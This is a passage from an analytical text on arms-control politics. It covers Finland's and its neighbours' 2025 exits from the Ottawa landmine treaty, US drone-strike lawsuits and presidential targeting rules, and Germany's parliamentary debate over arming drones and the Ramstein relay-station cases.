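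On 1 April 2025, the day before advance voting began in the municipal elections, the government announced that it would prepare to leave the Ottawa Convention and would raise defence spending to three percent of national output. Officials then asked 88 organisations for comments and received 42 replies, plus six from private individuals. According to the summary in Hankeikkuna (2025), the government's project register, the public authorities, companies and security associations that replied supported leaving, and most of the NGOs opposed it. On 28 May the government approved the proposal to withdraw and sent it to parliament (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament*, 2025).

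The Defence Committee made much the same military case for mines as the Pentagon had, and added that conscripts can learn to use them quickly. It also argued that mines deter attackers as no other weapon can, because soldiers fear them. The Foreign Affairs Committee noted that Russia sends masses of infantry forward in Ukraine regardless of losses. It said that drones and other advanced weapons complement mines but do not replace them.

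This is hard to reconcile with the memo of May 2023, in which officials wrote that other weapons had already replaced the mines. The two positions are closer on whether Finland needs mines at all. In 2025 the government argued that mines would be an effective addition to Finland's defences, which they could be even if they were not critical. The government was probably willing to leave a humanitarian treaty for a smaller military benefit than before. Outsiders cannot check how large that benefit is because the Defence Forces' full assessment is classified, though members of the two committees could read it.

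The treaty's withdrawal clause made the decision more urgent. A member that wants to leave must notify every other member, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. Its exit takes effect six months later, unless it is at war at that point. Several MPs argued that Finland therefore had to leave while it was still at peace. The clause gives any country that fears a war a reason to leave before one starts.

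Finland needed the consent of its government, parliament and president to leave, whereas American presidents have left treaties without a vote. A simple majority in parliament was enough because the withdrawal did not affect the constitution. On 19 June, MPs voted 157 to 18 to leave. Finland delivered its notice on 10 July, a hundred days after the April announcement (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025).

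Finland still belongs to the Amended Mines Protocol, the weaker agreement that the United States also joined, so it still cannot use undetectable mines. The committee welcomed a line in the proposal that lets Finland consider rejoining the Ottawa Treaty if its security improves. Rebuilding the stockpile of mines will take longer than leaving the treaty did. The committee thought the new mines would most likely be made in Finland, and Mikko Savola of the Centre Party suggested that Finland could also supply the Baltic states and Poland.

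### The eighteen votes against

All four MPs who spoke against leaving on 19 June belonged to the Left Alliance, which had supported joining the ban when it was in government in 2011. The party had only 11 seats, so at least seven of the 18 votes against leaving came from other parties, most probably from the Greens, who had not supported leaving in the spring. Pekka Haavisto, a former Green foreign minister, supported leaving but criticised the process.

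Veronika Honkasalo, who led the opposition in the debate, argued that a small country's security depends on other states keeping to treaties. She cited the foreign ministry's own assessment, in which officials called withdrawal "a negative signal" and warned that it could damage Finland's credibility on arms control. The Finnish Red Cross told the committee that leaving would encourage states to abandon the laws of war whenever war seemed near. It gave the ban on chemical weapons, which Russia has joined, as an example of a treaty Finland would not want others to leave.

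The government side replied that treaties had not protected Finland before. Ben Zyskowicz of the National Coalition recalled that the Soviet Union attacked in 1939 despite a non-aggression pact. Johannes Koskinen, the Social Democrat who chaired the committee, said that a few departures would narrow the treaty's coverage but not weaken the system, unless dozens of countries left. According to Ukrainian News' *Finland votes to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty over russian threat*, President Alexander Stubb called Russia "an aggressive, imperialist state" that uses mines ruthlessly. These arguments do not fully answer the Red Cross, because any country with a threatening neighbour could make them.

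The opponents also doubted that Finland could use mines responsibly. They said more than 80 percent of mine victims are civilians and about half are children. Tomi Immonen, a Finns Party MP and former engineer officer, answered that the army would first evacuate civilians, post armed guards at each minefield and clear the mines when the fighting ended. That is a more careful plan than most armies follow, but Finnish troops could guard and clear the minefields only if they held the ground or won it back.

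Martin Scheinin, a law professor, raised the most awkward objection for the government, arguing that the benefits it expected came from the way Russia uses mines, which international law forbids, and that a law-abiding Finland might not gain them. SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish peace research group, added that electronically activated mines would be very close to explosives the treaty already allows. If Finland meant to use electronically activated mines, it had little reason to leave. The committee supported developing them, but in June it argued mainly for cheap, simple mines that conscripts could use in large numbers.

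The Left Alliance lost two further votes. MPs rejected a ban on exporting mines by 156 votes to 18, and a demand for significantly more money for mine clearance by 118 to 56. Honkasalo said that clearance funding would fall. When the government presented its proposal to the Eduskunta, it put this funding at about €15 million for 2021 to 2025 and provisionally the same for 2026 to 2030, which is a cut only if inflation is taken into account.

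### The Baltic states, Poland and Ukraine

In March 2025, before Finland announced its plans, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the ban. All five countries gave notice between 27 June and 20 August.

| Country | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 to 14, April | December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107 to 0, May | December 2025 |
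| Estonia | 81 to 1, June | December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 to 18, June | January 2026 |
| Poland | 413 to 15 in the lower house, June | February 2026 |

Opposition to leaving was strongest in Latvia and Finland, but even there more than four in five votes, excluding abstentions, were to leave. The Arms Control Association says more countries have left the landmine ban than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines.

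Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the other members that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia has gained an "asymmetric advantage" from its mass use of mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The members met in Geneva in December 2025, without Ukraine, and affirmed in their final report that the treaty does not allow suspension. They also expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said the wording was too weak. The same week, Pete Hegseth signed the memo that loosened American landmine policy.

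The members have a strong legal case against Ukraine's suspension of the treaty, because a right to suspend it in wartime would defeat the rule that a country at war cannot leave. But they have no practical way to make Ukraine comply, and Ukraine's experience supports the Finnish argument for leaving before a war.

### Norway stays

Of the six NATO countries that border Russia, only Norway has stayed in the treaty. Its border with Russia, in the far north, is about 200 kilometres long. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that he regretted Finland's decision. He argued that if countries like Norway weakened their commitment, the stigma on mines would fade and warring groups elsewhere would find it easier to use them.

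Geography explains some of the difference. Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, and a Russian army could not threaten most of the population by crossing it. But Poland's border with Russia is about as short, though Poland also borders Belarus, from which Russia invaded Ukraine.

Domestic politics probably explains more. Norway had destroyed its own mines by 1996, hosted the conference that adopted the treaty in 1997 and has paid for mine clearance ever since. Norwegian People's Aid, one of the world's largest demining organisations, grew out of the labour movement, and the Labour Party was in government in 2025. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre had, as foreign minister, started the negotiations that led to the treaty against cluster munitions, which Finland never joined. Norway's armed forces also appear not to have campaigned for mines as General Jaakkola did, so Norwegian ministers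 could keep to the treaty without overruling their commanders. This explanation is inferred from who held office and what they had done before, which is weaker evidence than a recorded vote.

### A changed threat or a changed coalition?

One explanation for Finland's reversal is that Russia became more dangerous. The other is that different people came to power in Helsinki.

The pattern across countries favours the Russian threat as the explanation for leaving. Only Russia's neighbours left, and five of them did so within months of one another under quite different governments. In Finland, MPs changed their minds without changing parties. Johanna Ojala-Niemelä, a Social Democrat, told the Eduskunta that she had been an MP when Finland decided to join and was now deciding differently because the security situation had changed. The Eduskunta cast 157 votes to leave. The governing coalition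 had won a confidence vote by 99 to 80 earlier in the same sitting, so some fifty or more of the votes to leave must have come from the opposition.

The Russian threat explains the timing less well than the change of government does. In May 2023, after more than a year of war in Ukraine, a memo by Finnish officials still advised staying in the treaty. Parliament had approved NATO membership by then, and Timo Furuholm of the Left Alliance argued that NATO's protection made an old weapon less necessary. Then a party that had opposed the treaty since 2011 joined the cabinet, and a new defence minister asked the armed forces for another opinion. There were also new lessons from the war by then, particularly about massed infantry attacks, so the study might have reached the same conclusion under another minister. But someone had to order the study, and the officials who wrote the memo saw no need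 for one.

Both explanations are therefore partly true, and the armed forces' advice connects them. The armed forces did not want to give up mines in 2011, but parliament voted to do so by 110 to 47. When they asked for mines again in 2025, parliament agreed by 157 to 18. Their position changed less than politicians' willingness to defer to them, which most likely grew because of the war. The Social Democrats and the Centre Party both relied on the Defence Forces' assessment in 2025. In the worked example, a pivotal senator who defers to the generals gives them a veto, and Finland's generals gained a similar influence over a decision to loosen a rule. The change of government brought the question to parliament sooner than it might otherwise have come up.

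### Membership and casualties in late 2026

The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals. It had 162 in June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), and Global Rift gave the same number on 3 December. Five countries left, but the total fell by only four, probably because Lebanon decided to join. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked the five to rejoin quickly.

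Campaigners had warned that the exits would lead to more deaths. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that the consensus against mines was "starting to fracture" (Radio Canada International's *Finland's lawmakers vote to leave land mine treaty; boosts defenses against Russia*). The latest casualty figures cannot show whether these warnings were right, because the first European withdrawals took effect only in the last days of 2025. Landmine Monitor counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives that year, up from 6,270 the year before and the most since 2020. About 84 percent were civilians. About half the casualties were in two countries outside the treaty, with 1,891 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria (Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

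## Lawsuits, Congress and the rules for American drone strikes

No treaty bans armed drones. Americans have argued over whom the president may use them to kill outside a war zone, who must approve the strikes, and how much the public may learn. Opponents lost their lawsuits over killings but won several seeking the release of documents. Presidents kept control of the rules for strikes, and since 2013 the rules have changed each time the White House has changed party.

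### The strikes and the legal case for them

The disputed strikes took place outside recognised war zones, mainly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command carried them out, mostly with missiles fired from drones. Targeted strikes were meant to kill a known person, while signature strikes were aimed at unidentified people based on their behaviour, movements and associates.

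The first American drone strike in Yemen was in 2002. George W. Bush's administration carried out about 50 counterterrorism strikes, and Barack Obama's administration reported 473 outside war zones from 2009 to 2015. By the official count, those 473 strikes killed 2,372 to 2,581 members of terrorist groups and 64 to 116 non-combatants, or roughly one non-combatant for every four to seven strikes. Officials conceded that the true number of non-combatants killed could be closer to 900, or nearly two per strike. Former Air Force personnel told a court that colleagues had often recorded unidentified dead as "enemy kills".

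Under domestic law, the government relied on the Authorization for Use of Military Force, a statute Congress passed a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Successive administrations applied it to al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces", wherever they were. Under international law, the government claimed to be acting in self-defence within a continuing armed conflict. Many legal experts and allied governments replied that there was no armed conflict in places like Yemen, and that strikes there therefore had to meet the stricter standards of human rights law (Siemion, 2017, *Presidential Policy Guidance*).

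The government set extra conditions for killing American citizens. In a November 2011 white paper, the Justice Department argued that a strike on a citizen was lawful if the person posed an imminent threat, capture was not feasible and the strike complied with the laws of war. *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* (Ravert, 2026) notes that the department's loose definition of "imminent" raised questions about when and how it applied these conditions.

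### Suits over the killings

Anwar al-Aulaqi was an American citizen and a leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. He had helped prepare the man who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. In August 2010 his father, Nasser, asked a federal court to bar the government from killing Anwar unless he posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat that nothing short of lethal force could stop. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, ruling that the father had no standing to assert his son's rights and that at least some of the issues were political questions, which courts leave to the elected branches. Anwar could have asserted his own rights, but he was in hiding and had declared that he would never surrender.

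A drone strike killed Anwar al-Aulaqi and Samir Khan, both Americans, on 30 September 2011. Two weeks later, a strike aimed at someone else killed al-Aulaqi's teenage son, Abdulrahman. The families sued the responsible officials personally for damages. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed that case too, in *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), but for a different reason.

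Collyer rejected the government's argument that the case was a political question, according to Just Security, a legal website. She also found it plausible that the killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi had violated his right to due process, the Congressional Research Service reported. But Congress had passed no statute allowing the families to claim damages, so they relied on *Bivens*. In that 1971 case, the Supreme Court let a man sue federal officers for violating his constitutional rights although no such statute existed. Courts refuse to extend *Bivens* when "special factors" advise against it, and Collyer counted national security, foreign policy and the military chain of command among them. Both sides agreed that the families had no other remedy. Nasser al-Aulaqi had also been unable to sue before the strike, because the rights at stake were not his.

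The third suit concerned two Yemenis whom nobody accused of terrorism. In *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States*, Brown recounts the family's allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. In August 2012 Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam, gave a sermon in the village of Khashamir challenging al-Qaeda to justify its attacks on civilians. Five days later three strangers came looking for him. He was afraid of them, so he took along Waleed bin Ali Jaber, one of the village's two policemen. When they met the strangers near the mosque that evening, four missiles killed all five men.

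The family argued that the strangers were the targets and that the operators could have hit them earlier, on the empty road, or had them arrested. There were checkpoints on both roads into the village and a Yemeni military base within three kilometres. Yemen's government ordered a "condolence" payment of about $55,000. Later an official of its National Security Bureau offered $100,000 in American currency. He first said the money came from the United States, then took that back when a relative asked him to put it in writing.

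The family asked American judges only to declare the strike unlawful. They also sued in Germany over its part in American drone operations. In June 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the American case raised a political question. It followed its 2010 decision on the American bombing of El-Shifa, a Sudanese factory whose owners said it made medicine. Under that decision, judges may rule on whether the government had legal authority to act, but not on whether an attack was wise or mistaken. The family's claims depended on whether the strike was necessary and whether the danger to bystanders was excessive. The court treated both as military judgements. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2017.

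Loeb (2017), in *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim*, accepted that the ruling followed the court's precedents but thought the court was wrong to refuse a claim about extrajudicial killing, since Congress had passed a law on the subject. The problem with the precedent is that whether a particular strike was lawful nearly always depends on facts such as whether the target could have been captured. If judges may not examine those facts, they can review the president's general authority but can hardly ever decide whether a particular killing was lawful.

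Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and then a separate one criticising the law she had just applied. She thought the El-Shifa rule was sensible for a single military response to a single threat, but "wholly inadequate" for a standing programme in which the government would repeat the same procedure hundreds or thousands of times. She also doubted that anyone else would supervise the strikes. Presidents were slow to fill the executive's oversight boards, she wrote, and "congressional oversight is a joke". She called on Congress and the president to set a clear policy, but her opinion bound neither.

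The family had also cited the rules Obama wrote for strikes in 2013. Brown answered that a president may regulate himself while in office, but that this does not give courts the power to enforce his rules.

### Suits for documents

The Freedom of Information Act allows anyone to request government records and requires the agency to justify a refusal. Plaintiffs suing under the act therefore did not have to show that a strike had injured them, and judges did not have to assess any strike.

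In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for its records on drone killings. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, which lawyers call a Glomar response. It argued that even admitting to having records would reveal that it had an interest in drone strikes.

An agency cannot keep secret what the government has already officially acknowledged, and officials had often talked about drones in public. In 2009 Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, called strikes in Pakistan "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leaders. Obama discussed them in an online forum in January 2012, and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, defended them in a speech that April. In March 2013 the appeals court ruled in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (Garland 2013) that the CIA's position was neither logical nor plausible. Garland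 wrote that it "beggars belief" that an agency with an interest in drone strikes would have no documents about them.

The victory led to little disclosure. The CIA admitted to having 12 legal memoranda and thousands of other relevant documents. The case then returned to Judge Collyer, who held that the agency had to release only a redacted version of one white paper, Courthouse News reported.

The *New York Times* and the ACLU got more from their joined cases against the Justice Department, which sought the legal memo justifying the killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi and led to the Second Circuit's decision in *The New York Times Company v. United States* (2014). According to EPIC's *New York Times v. DOJ*, a privacy group's summary of the case, the judges held that the government had given up its right to keep the analysis secret because senior officials had assured the public that the killings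 were lawful and the department had released a detailed account of its reasoning. The government published the July 2010 memo on 23 June 2014. In December 2016 the same court ruled that the government did not have to release any other documents in the case (ACLU).

Finnemore and Sikkink would count officials' public justifications for drone strikes as evidence of a norm, and judges also used them to order disclosure. This may give later administrations a reason to say less. Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook* points out that officials gave no speech and released no fact sheet when Joe Biden approved new rules in 2022, though they may simply have wanted to keep terrorism out of the news.

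Lawsuits also led the government to release the rules themselves. The Obama administration had published a three-page summary of its 2013 rules, but it released a redacted version of the full text only in August 2016, when a court seemed likely to order it. Requests and lawsuits by the ACLU and the *New York Times* led to the release of the 2017 rules in 2021 and the 2022 rules in 2023. Without these suits, the public could have compared the three sets of rules only through summaries and leaks.

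### Four sets of presidential rules

The executive branch made each set of rules, as it did the landmine policies. Obama's officials began drafting theirs partly because they feared losing the 2012 election and handing Mitt Romney a drone programme with no written limits. They also worried about the precedent they were setting for other countries acquiring armed drones.

The first three columns draw on the texts that Siemion reproduces and on two declassified but partly blacked-out White House documents, *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) and *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2023).

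| | 2013, Obama | 2017, Trump | 2022, Biden | 30 January 2025, Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules apply | Outside "areas of active hostilities" | Anywhere abroad | Outside "areas of active hostilities" | As in 2017 |
| Who approves | President approves the plan. Agency heads approve a named target if all relevant cabinet-level officials agree and the president has been told; otherwise the president decides | President approves plans against new groups and in some other cases. Agencies then choose targets under the plan | President approves each country plan and each named target | As in 2017 |
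| Who may be targeted | A person who poses a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons" | Members of a group that is fighting the United States or poses such a threat | A named member of a terrorist group who personally poses such a threat | As in 2017 |
| Harm to civilians | "Near certainty" of no deaths or injuries | "Near certainty", with exceptions in approved plans | "Near certainty", unless the president approves an exception | As in 2017 |
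| Capture | Must not be feasible | "Generally preferred" | Must not be feasible | As in 2017 |

The biggest change in 2017 was applying the threat test to the group instead of the person. A low-ranking fighter who threatened no American became a permissible target if his group met the test. Biden restored the test for individuals and made approval stricter than it was under Obama by no longer letting agency heads approve a named target themselves.

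Critics disagree about how bad the 2017 rules were. The ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* called them an open-ended authorisation. The *Just Security* article favoured stricter rules than Obama's, but found the 2017 rules "far better than might have been expected" because career officials had drafted them and kept the near-certainty standard for civilians. The text of the rules better supports *Just Security*'s view, while the strongest evidence for the ACLU's view comes from how they were applied. Biden's officials reportedly found that in some countries Trump's administration had kept "near certainty" for women and children but accepted only "reasonable certainty" that a strike would not kill civilian men. The 2017 rules allowed such exceptions.

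All the rules had exceptions. Obama's did not apply in Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria, or for a time in parts of Libya. In 2017 Trump exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from them before he had written his own. A president could loosen the rules for a whole region by reclassifying it. In August 2021 a strike in Kabul, where the near-certainty standard did not apply, killed ten civilians. Biden's rules left agencies free to defend foreign partners under attack, and the ACLU complained that his administration often used this "collective self-defense" argument to justify strikes in Somalia.

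It is hard to tell how many lives the rules saved. *Just Security* reports that outside groups generally recorded fewer civilian casualties where Obama's rules applied, but that strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Libya rose for a time after he signed them. The official death toll for 2009 to 2015 combines strikes from before and after the rules, so it can't be used to measure their effect.

Biden suspended Trump's rules on his first day in office, but a review planned for 60 days took more than twenty months. His own rules lasted a little over two years. Trump cancelled them ten days into his second term and brought back the 2017 text, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, which covers 2025.

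### What Congress did

Some members of Congress knew about the plan to kill Anwar al-Aulaqi long before the public did. Attorney General Eric Holder wrote to Patrick Leahy, the senator behind the landmine moratorium, that the administration had told the oversight committees in February 2010 that it had approved lethal force. That was more than a year and a half before the strike. Other members had trouble getting information. The House Judiciary Committee asked for the legal memos behind the white paper and did not get them, although the Senate Judiciary Committee had received them by April 2013.

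In March 2013 Rand Paul, a Republican senator, held up Brennan's confirmation as CIA director by speaking for 13 hours. He wanted to know whether the president could lawfully kill an American citizen on American soil. Holder replied the next day that the president had no authority to use a drone there against a citizen who was not engaged in combat. The Senate then confirmed Brennan. Holder's answer applied only to the United States, where there had been no strikes, and Paul won no change to the rules for Yemen or Pakistan.

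Ravert counts four congressional hearings on drone strikes between 2008 and 2017 and finds that none led directly to legislation. Bills to protect citizens from drone strikes and to take the strikes away from the CIA all failed. He blames the speed of the strikes, legal doubt over whether they needed authorisation, and the division of oversight between the intelligence and armed services committees, neither of which saw everything.

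Congress did more with reporting requirements. In July 2016 Obama ordered the government to publish the number of strikes and civilian deaths every year. Trump cancelled that requirement in March 2019, and Biden's 2022 policy reportedly did not restore it. A 2017 statute requiring the Pentagon to report civilian deaths annually stayed in force, but it did not cover the CIA.

The same statute requires the president to tell Congress about changes in the legal and policy frameworks for using force. Presidents of both parties have complied. In November 2022 Biden reported his new rules to Congress in the White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022), and Trump's report for 2025 recorded their cancellation, so the duty to report has outlasted those rules. But the president decides how much to explain. Trump's report lists Somalia among the countries where the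 United States used force in 2025, and its entry on the law there reads only "No change".

Stopping strikes is harder than requiring reports on them. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases. A drone strike is over in minutes and puts no American at risk, so presidents can argue that the deadline does not apply. Obama's lawyers made a similar argument about the air campaign in Libya in 2011.

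Congress can also vote to end hostilities, but the president can veto the resolution. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Both chambers then passed a resolution against further hostilities with Iran, by 55 votes to 45 in the Senate. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate vote to override him fell well short of the two-thirds required.

The same difficulty returned in early September 2025, when Trump ordered a strike on a boat that officials said was carrying drugs for a Venezuelan gang. The strike killed 11 people, and by 11 November at least 15 more strikes had brought the number of dead above 60. The administration based its legal case on the president's constitutional powers and self-defence against traffickers it had designated as terrorists, not on the 2001 statute. On 3 November it said that the strikes were not "hostilities" under the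 War Powers Resolution. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in October against a resolution to stop the boat strikes, and 51 to 49 in November against one to block military action against Venezuela. The House narrowly rejected two similar resolutions in December.

Even if these resolutions had passed, Trump could have vetoed them. As in the worked example, the president is a veto player over any new limit on his own strikes, so the support of just over a third of either chamber is enough to preserve his freedom to strike. The same veto power makes the 2001 statute hard to repeal. In December 2025 Trump signed Congress's repeal of a similar authorisation, for the war in Iraq, but this barely limited him because American forces continued to operate in Iraq and Syria under the 2001 law.

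### Public opinion

Legislators had little electoral reason to resist. In a 2015 Pew poll that Brown cited, 58 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes and 35 percent disapproved. Nearly half were very concerned about danger to civilians, but only 29 percent were very concerned about whether the strikes were legal.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that such polls overstate support because their questions assume that the targets are militants and the strikes are lawful. In a survey experiment, she found that support fell when the questions raised doubts about those assumptions. In a later experiment, Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace showed Americans different criticisms of the strikes. Criticism based on international law reduced support, while doubts about military effectiveness had less effect. This suggests that legal arguments can change people's minds even when few of them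 name legality as a concern. But the experiments measured opinion just after respondents had read a criticism, and voters outside a survey usually hear the government's reply as well.

### The American position abroad

Obama's government wanted other countries to accept its strikes as lawful and to be careful with drones of their own. In October 2016 the United States and more than forty other governments issued a joint declaration that international law applies to armed drones and that exporters should consider how buyers are likely to use them. The declaration was not binding, and China and Israel, both important exporters, did not join it.

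The United States then loosened its export rules. In 2018 Trump's administration allowed manufacturers to sell armed drones directly to foreign governments, instead of through the American government. The larger obstacle was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among supplier countries with a presumption against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In July 2020 the administration decided that drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour would no longer face that presumption, which made it easier to export the Reaper, the main American strike drone. Biden kept the change. In September 2025 Trump's administration went further and decided to review exports of large drones as if they were crewed military aircraft.

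None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. Congress can still try to block a particular sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it.

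## Germany's long argument over armed drones

In Germany the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must approve both foreign deployments and expensive weapons. Its members argued for eight years before approving the purchase of missiles for a drone. Meanwhile, American drones over Yemen depended on a relay station in Germany, and the Bundestag had no vote on its use. The Yemeni family that sued in American courts over a 2012 strike also sued the German government over the station.

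### What the Bundestag must approve

The German constitution, the Basic Law, does not mention sending the armed forces abroad, but in 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Bundestag must consent to every deployment outside Germany. Parliament's research service describes the procedure in *The Bundestag's role in the foreign, development, and defence policies of Germany* (2026). Members vote on each mission separately, before it begins and again when the government wants to extend it. They may not pass a law giving the government general permission. In an emergency, ministers can send soldiers first and ask for consent afterwards. The rule applies even when NATO invokes its mutual defence clause, the service wrote in *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025), though a refusal would probably conflict with Germany's obligations to its allies.

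The Bundestag approved more than 70 requests to start or extend deployments between 2005 and September 2013 and rejected none, according to *When Germany Sends Troops Abroad* (2013), a study by the Berlin think tank SWP. Members may have agreed to whatever ministers wanted, or ministers may have asked only for missions they expected members to accept. The Bundestag elects the chancellor, and the governing parties normally have a majority there, so ministers can usually find out in advance what will pass.

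The Bundestag also has power over military purchases. Its Budget and Defence Committees must vote on each one above €25 million, and members can ask for changes before they agree. No new law is necessary, so the government can buy a weapon quickly once the committees approve, but they can also block the purchase.

In practice, a coalition partner is best placed to stop a purchase. German governing parties usually agree not to vote against each other, so each can block a purchase while the coalition lasts, even if most members of the Bundestag support it.

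### From the first hearing to the missiles

In June 2014 the Defence Committee held a public hearing on the legal, ethical and military questions about armed drones. The defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, then said she wanted a drone that could carry weapons, but that the Bundestag would decide whether to arm it. Her Christian Democrats governed with the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD), who blocked the lease of the Heron TP, a large Israeli drone, in June 2017, three months before an election.

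The two parties formed another coalition, and in June 2018 the Budget Committee approved the lease of five Heron TPs for nearly €900 million. The aircraft could carry missiles, but the lease did not include any. The coalition parties had agreed that the Bundestag would decide on weapons separately after a legal and ethical assessment, so the SPD could vote for the drones without voting to arm them.

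By December 2020 the defence ministry had a contract for the missiles ready. The SPD had indicated it would agree, but then refused. Its co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin, as DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020) reported. He also said the Bundestag had not debated the matter enough, which both supporters and opponents of armed drones found hard to believe after so many years. Tobias Lindner of the Greens, who opposed arming the drones, told the SPD to pick a side.

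Soldiers told the ministry's hearings that they had watched through unarmed drones as attackers struck German camps and patrols, and could only call in fighter jets, which took time to arrive. Opponents pointed to American targeted killings and feared that Germany would relax its own limits once it had the weapon. They also thought armed drones might draw Germany, which had preferred to send trainers and reconnaissance rather than combat troops, into more dangerous missions.

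Anja Dahlmann, a drone expert at SWP, thought the need for armed drones and their benefit both depended on the mission. They could help against insurgents, she told DW, but five aircraft divided among several missions would make little difference. They were unnecessary for defending Germany itself, because an enemy with air defences would soon shoot down an aircraft as slow as the Heron TP.

The SPD was in the minority, since the Christian Democrats, the business-friendly Free Democrats and the far-right AfD all favoured arming the drones and together held more than half the seats. But the Christian Democrats would not break with their coalition partner to pass the purchase with opposition votes. The SPD was also divided. Eva Högl, an SPD member and the Bundestag's commissioner for the armed forces, thought armed drones would make soldiers safer, provided that the Bundestag controlled the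 rules for using them. The party had also just approved money for the Eurodrone, a European aircraft that will carry weapons. The SPD's refusal therefore delayed armed drones without ruling them out, and it came nine months before the next election.

After that election the SPD formed a government with the Greens and the Free Democrats. Their coalition agreement of November 2021 promised to make armed drones possible before the next election, under binding and transparent conditions, to protect soldiers on missions abroad. It also rejected extrajudicial killings. In April 2022 the committees approved 140 missiles for the Heron TP, at a cost of about €150 million. The conditions of the approval again ruled out extrajudicial killing. Members also used the approval to strengthen their control over deployments, by allowing commanders to use the missiles only on missions for which the Bundestag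 had expressly approved armed drones.

### How much did the war in Ukraine explain?

The coalition promised to arm the drones three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, although the committees did not vote until six weeks after the invasion. In June 2021 a Green party conference had already voted, by 347 to 343, to stop ruling out armed drones. The main change came before the invasion, in the two parties that had been opposed or undecided, while most Germans still expected peace in Europe.

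It is less clear why the SPD changed its mind. Its new coalition partner, the Free Democrats, wanted armed drones, but so had its old one, the Christian Democrats. The party may have found it harder to refuse soldiers protection once its own chancellor was responsible for them. The conditions probably helped too, because they addressed the concern that Germany would copy the American strikes.

The invasion helps explain why the vote came so soon. The coalition had until 2025 to keep its promise, and the SPD had backed out once before. After February 2022, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces, his party would have found it very awkward to hold up a purchase of this size. But the war did little to strengthen the military case for this drone. If Dahlmann was right, the Heron TP would not survive long in a war like Ukraine's, and the missions it was meant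 for were ending. German troops had left Afghanistan in 2021 and left Mali in 2023.

### Ramstein in the German courts

The Bundestag must approve missions by German soldiers but not by American ones. American forces use Ramstein Air Base, in south-western Germany, under treaties on the stationing of allied troops. Because of the curvature of the earth, a pilot in the United States cannot reach a drone over Yemen through a single satellite, so the control signal travels by fibre-optic cable to Ramstein, where a relay station sends it on by satellite. In 2010 and 2011 the Americans told the German defence ministry about the planned station, and in December 2011 the ministry replied that it had no objections.

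Three members of the bin Ali Jaber family sued the German government in Cologne in October 2014, asking the court to make it stop the United States from using Ramstein Air Base for strikes in Yemen. They relied on the right to life in the Basic Law. German courts have long held that this right requires the state to protect people's lives from others as well as not to take them itself. The question was whether the state also owed this protection to Yemenis in Yemen when the danger came from an ally.

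In May 2015, the administrative court in Cologne dismissed the case over the United States' use of its base for lethal strikes. It held that judges could ask only whether the government's view of international law was reasonable, and found that it was. Yemen was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda's local branch, and the Yemeni government had agreed to American strikes (Talmon, 2021).

In March 2019 the appeal court in Münster came close to giving the family what it wanted. The American judges had treated the strike as a political question, but the Münster judges held that the lawfulness of drone strikes was a legal question, and that they had to answer it because the strikes depended on German territory. They accepted that the conflict in Yemen made some strikes lawful. In such a conflict, however, an army may attack only people with a continuous fighting role in the enemy group, and civilians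 while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. American officials spoke of a single worldwide war against al-Qaeda and its associates, and the judges doubted that the officials distinguished properly between fighters and mere supporters. There were also reports of strikes on members of the group's religious and propaganda wings.

The court ordered ministers to make sure that the US drone strikes complied with international law and, if necessary, to press the Americans to comply, by whatever means the ministers thought suitable. It did not order the government to close Ramstein to drone operations. Rešlová's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* reproduces the judges' summary of their ruling in English.

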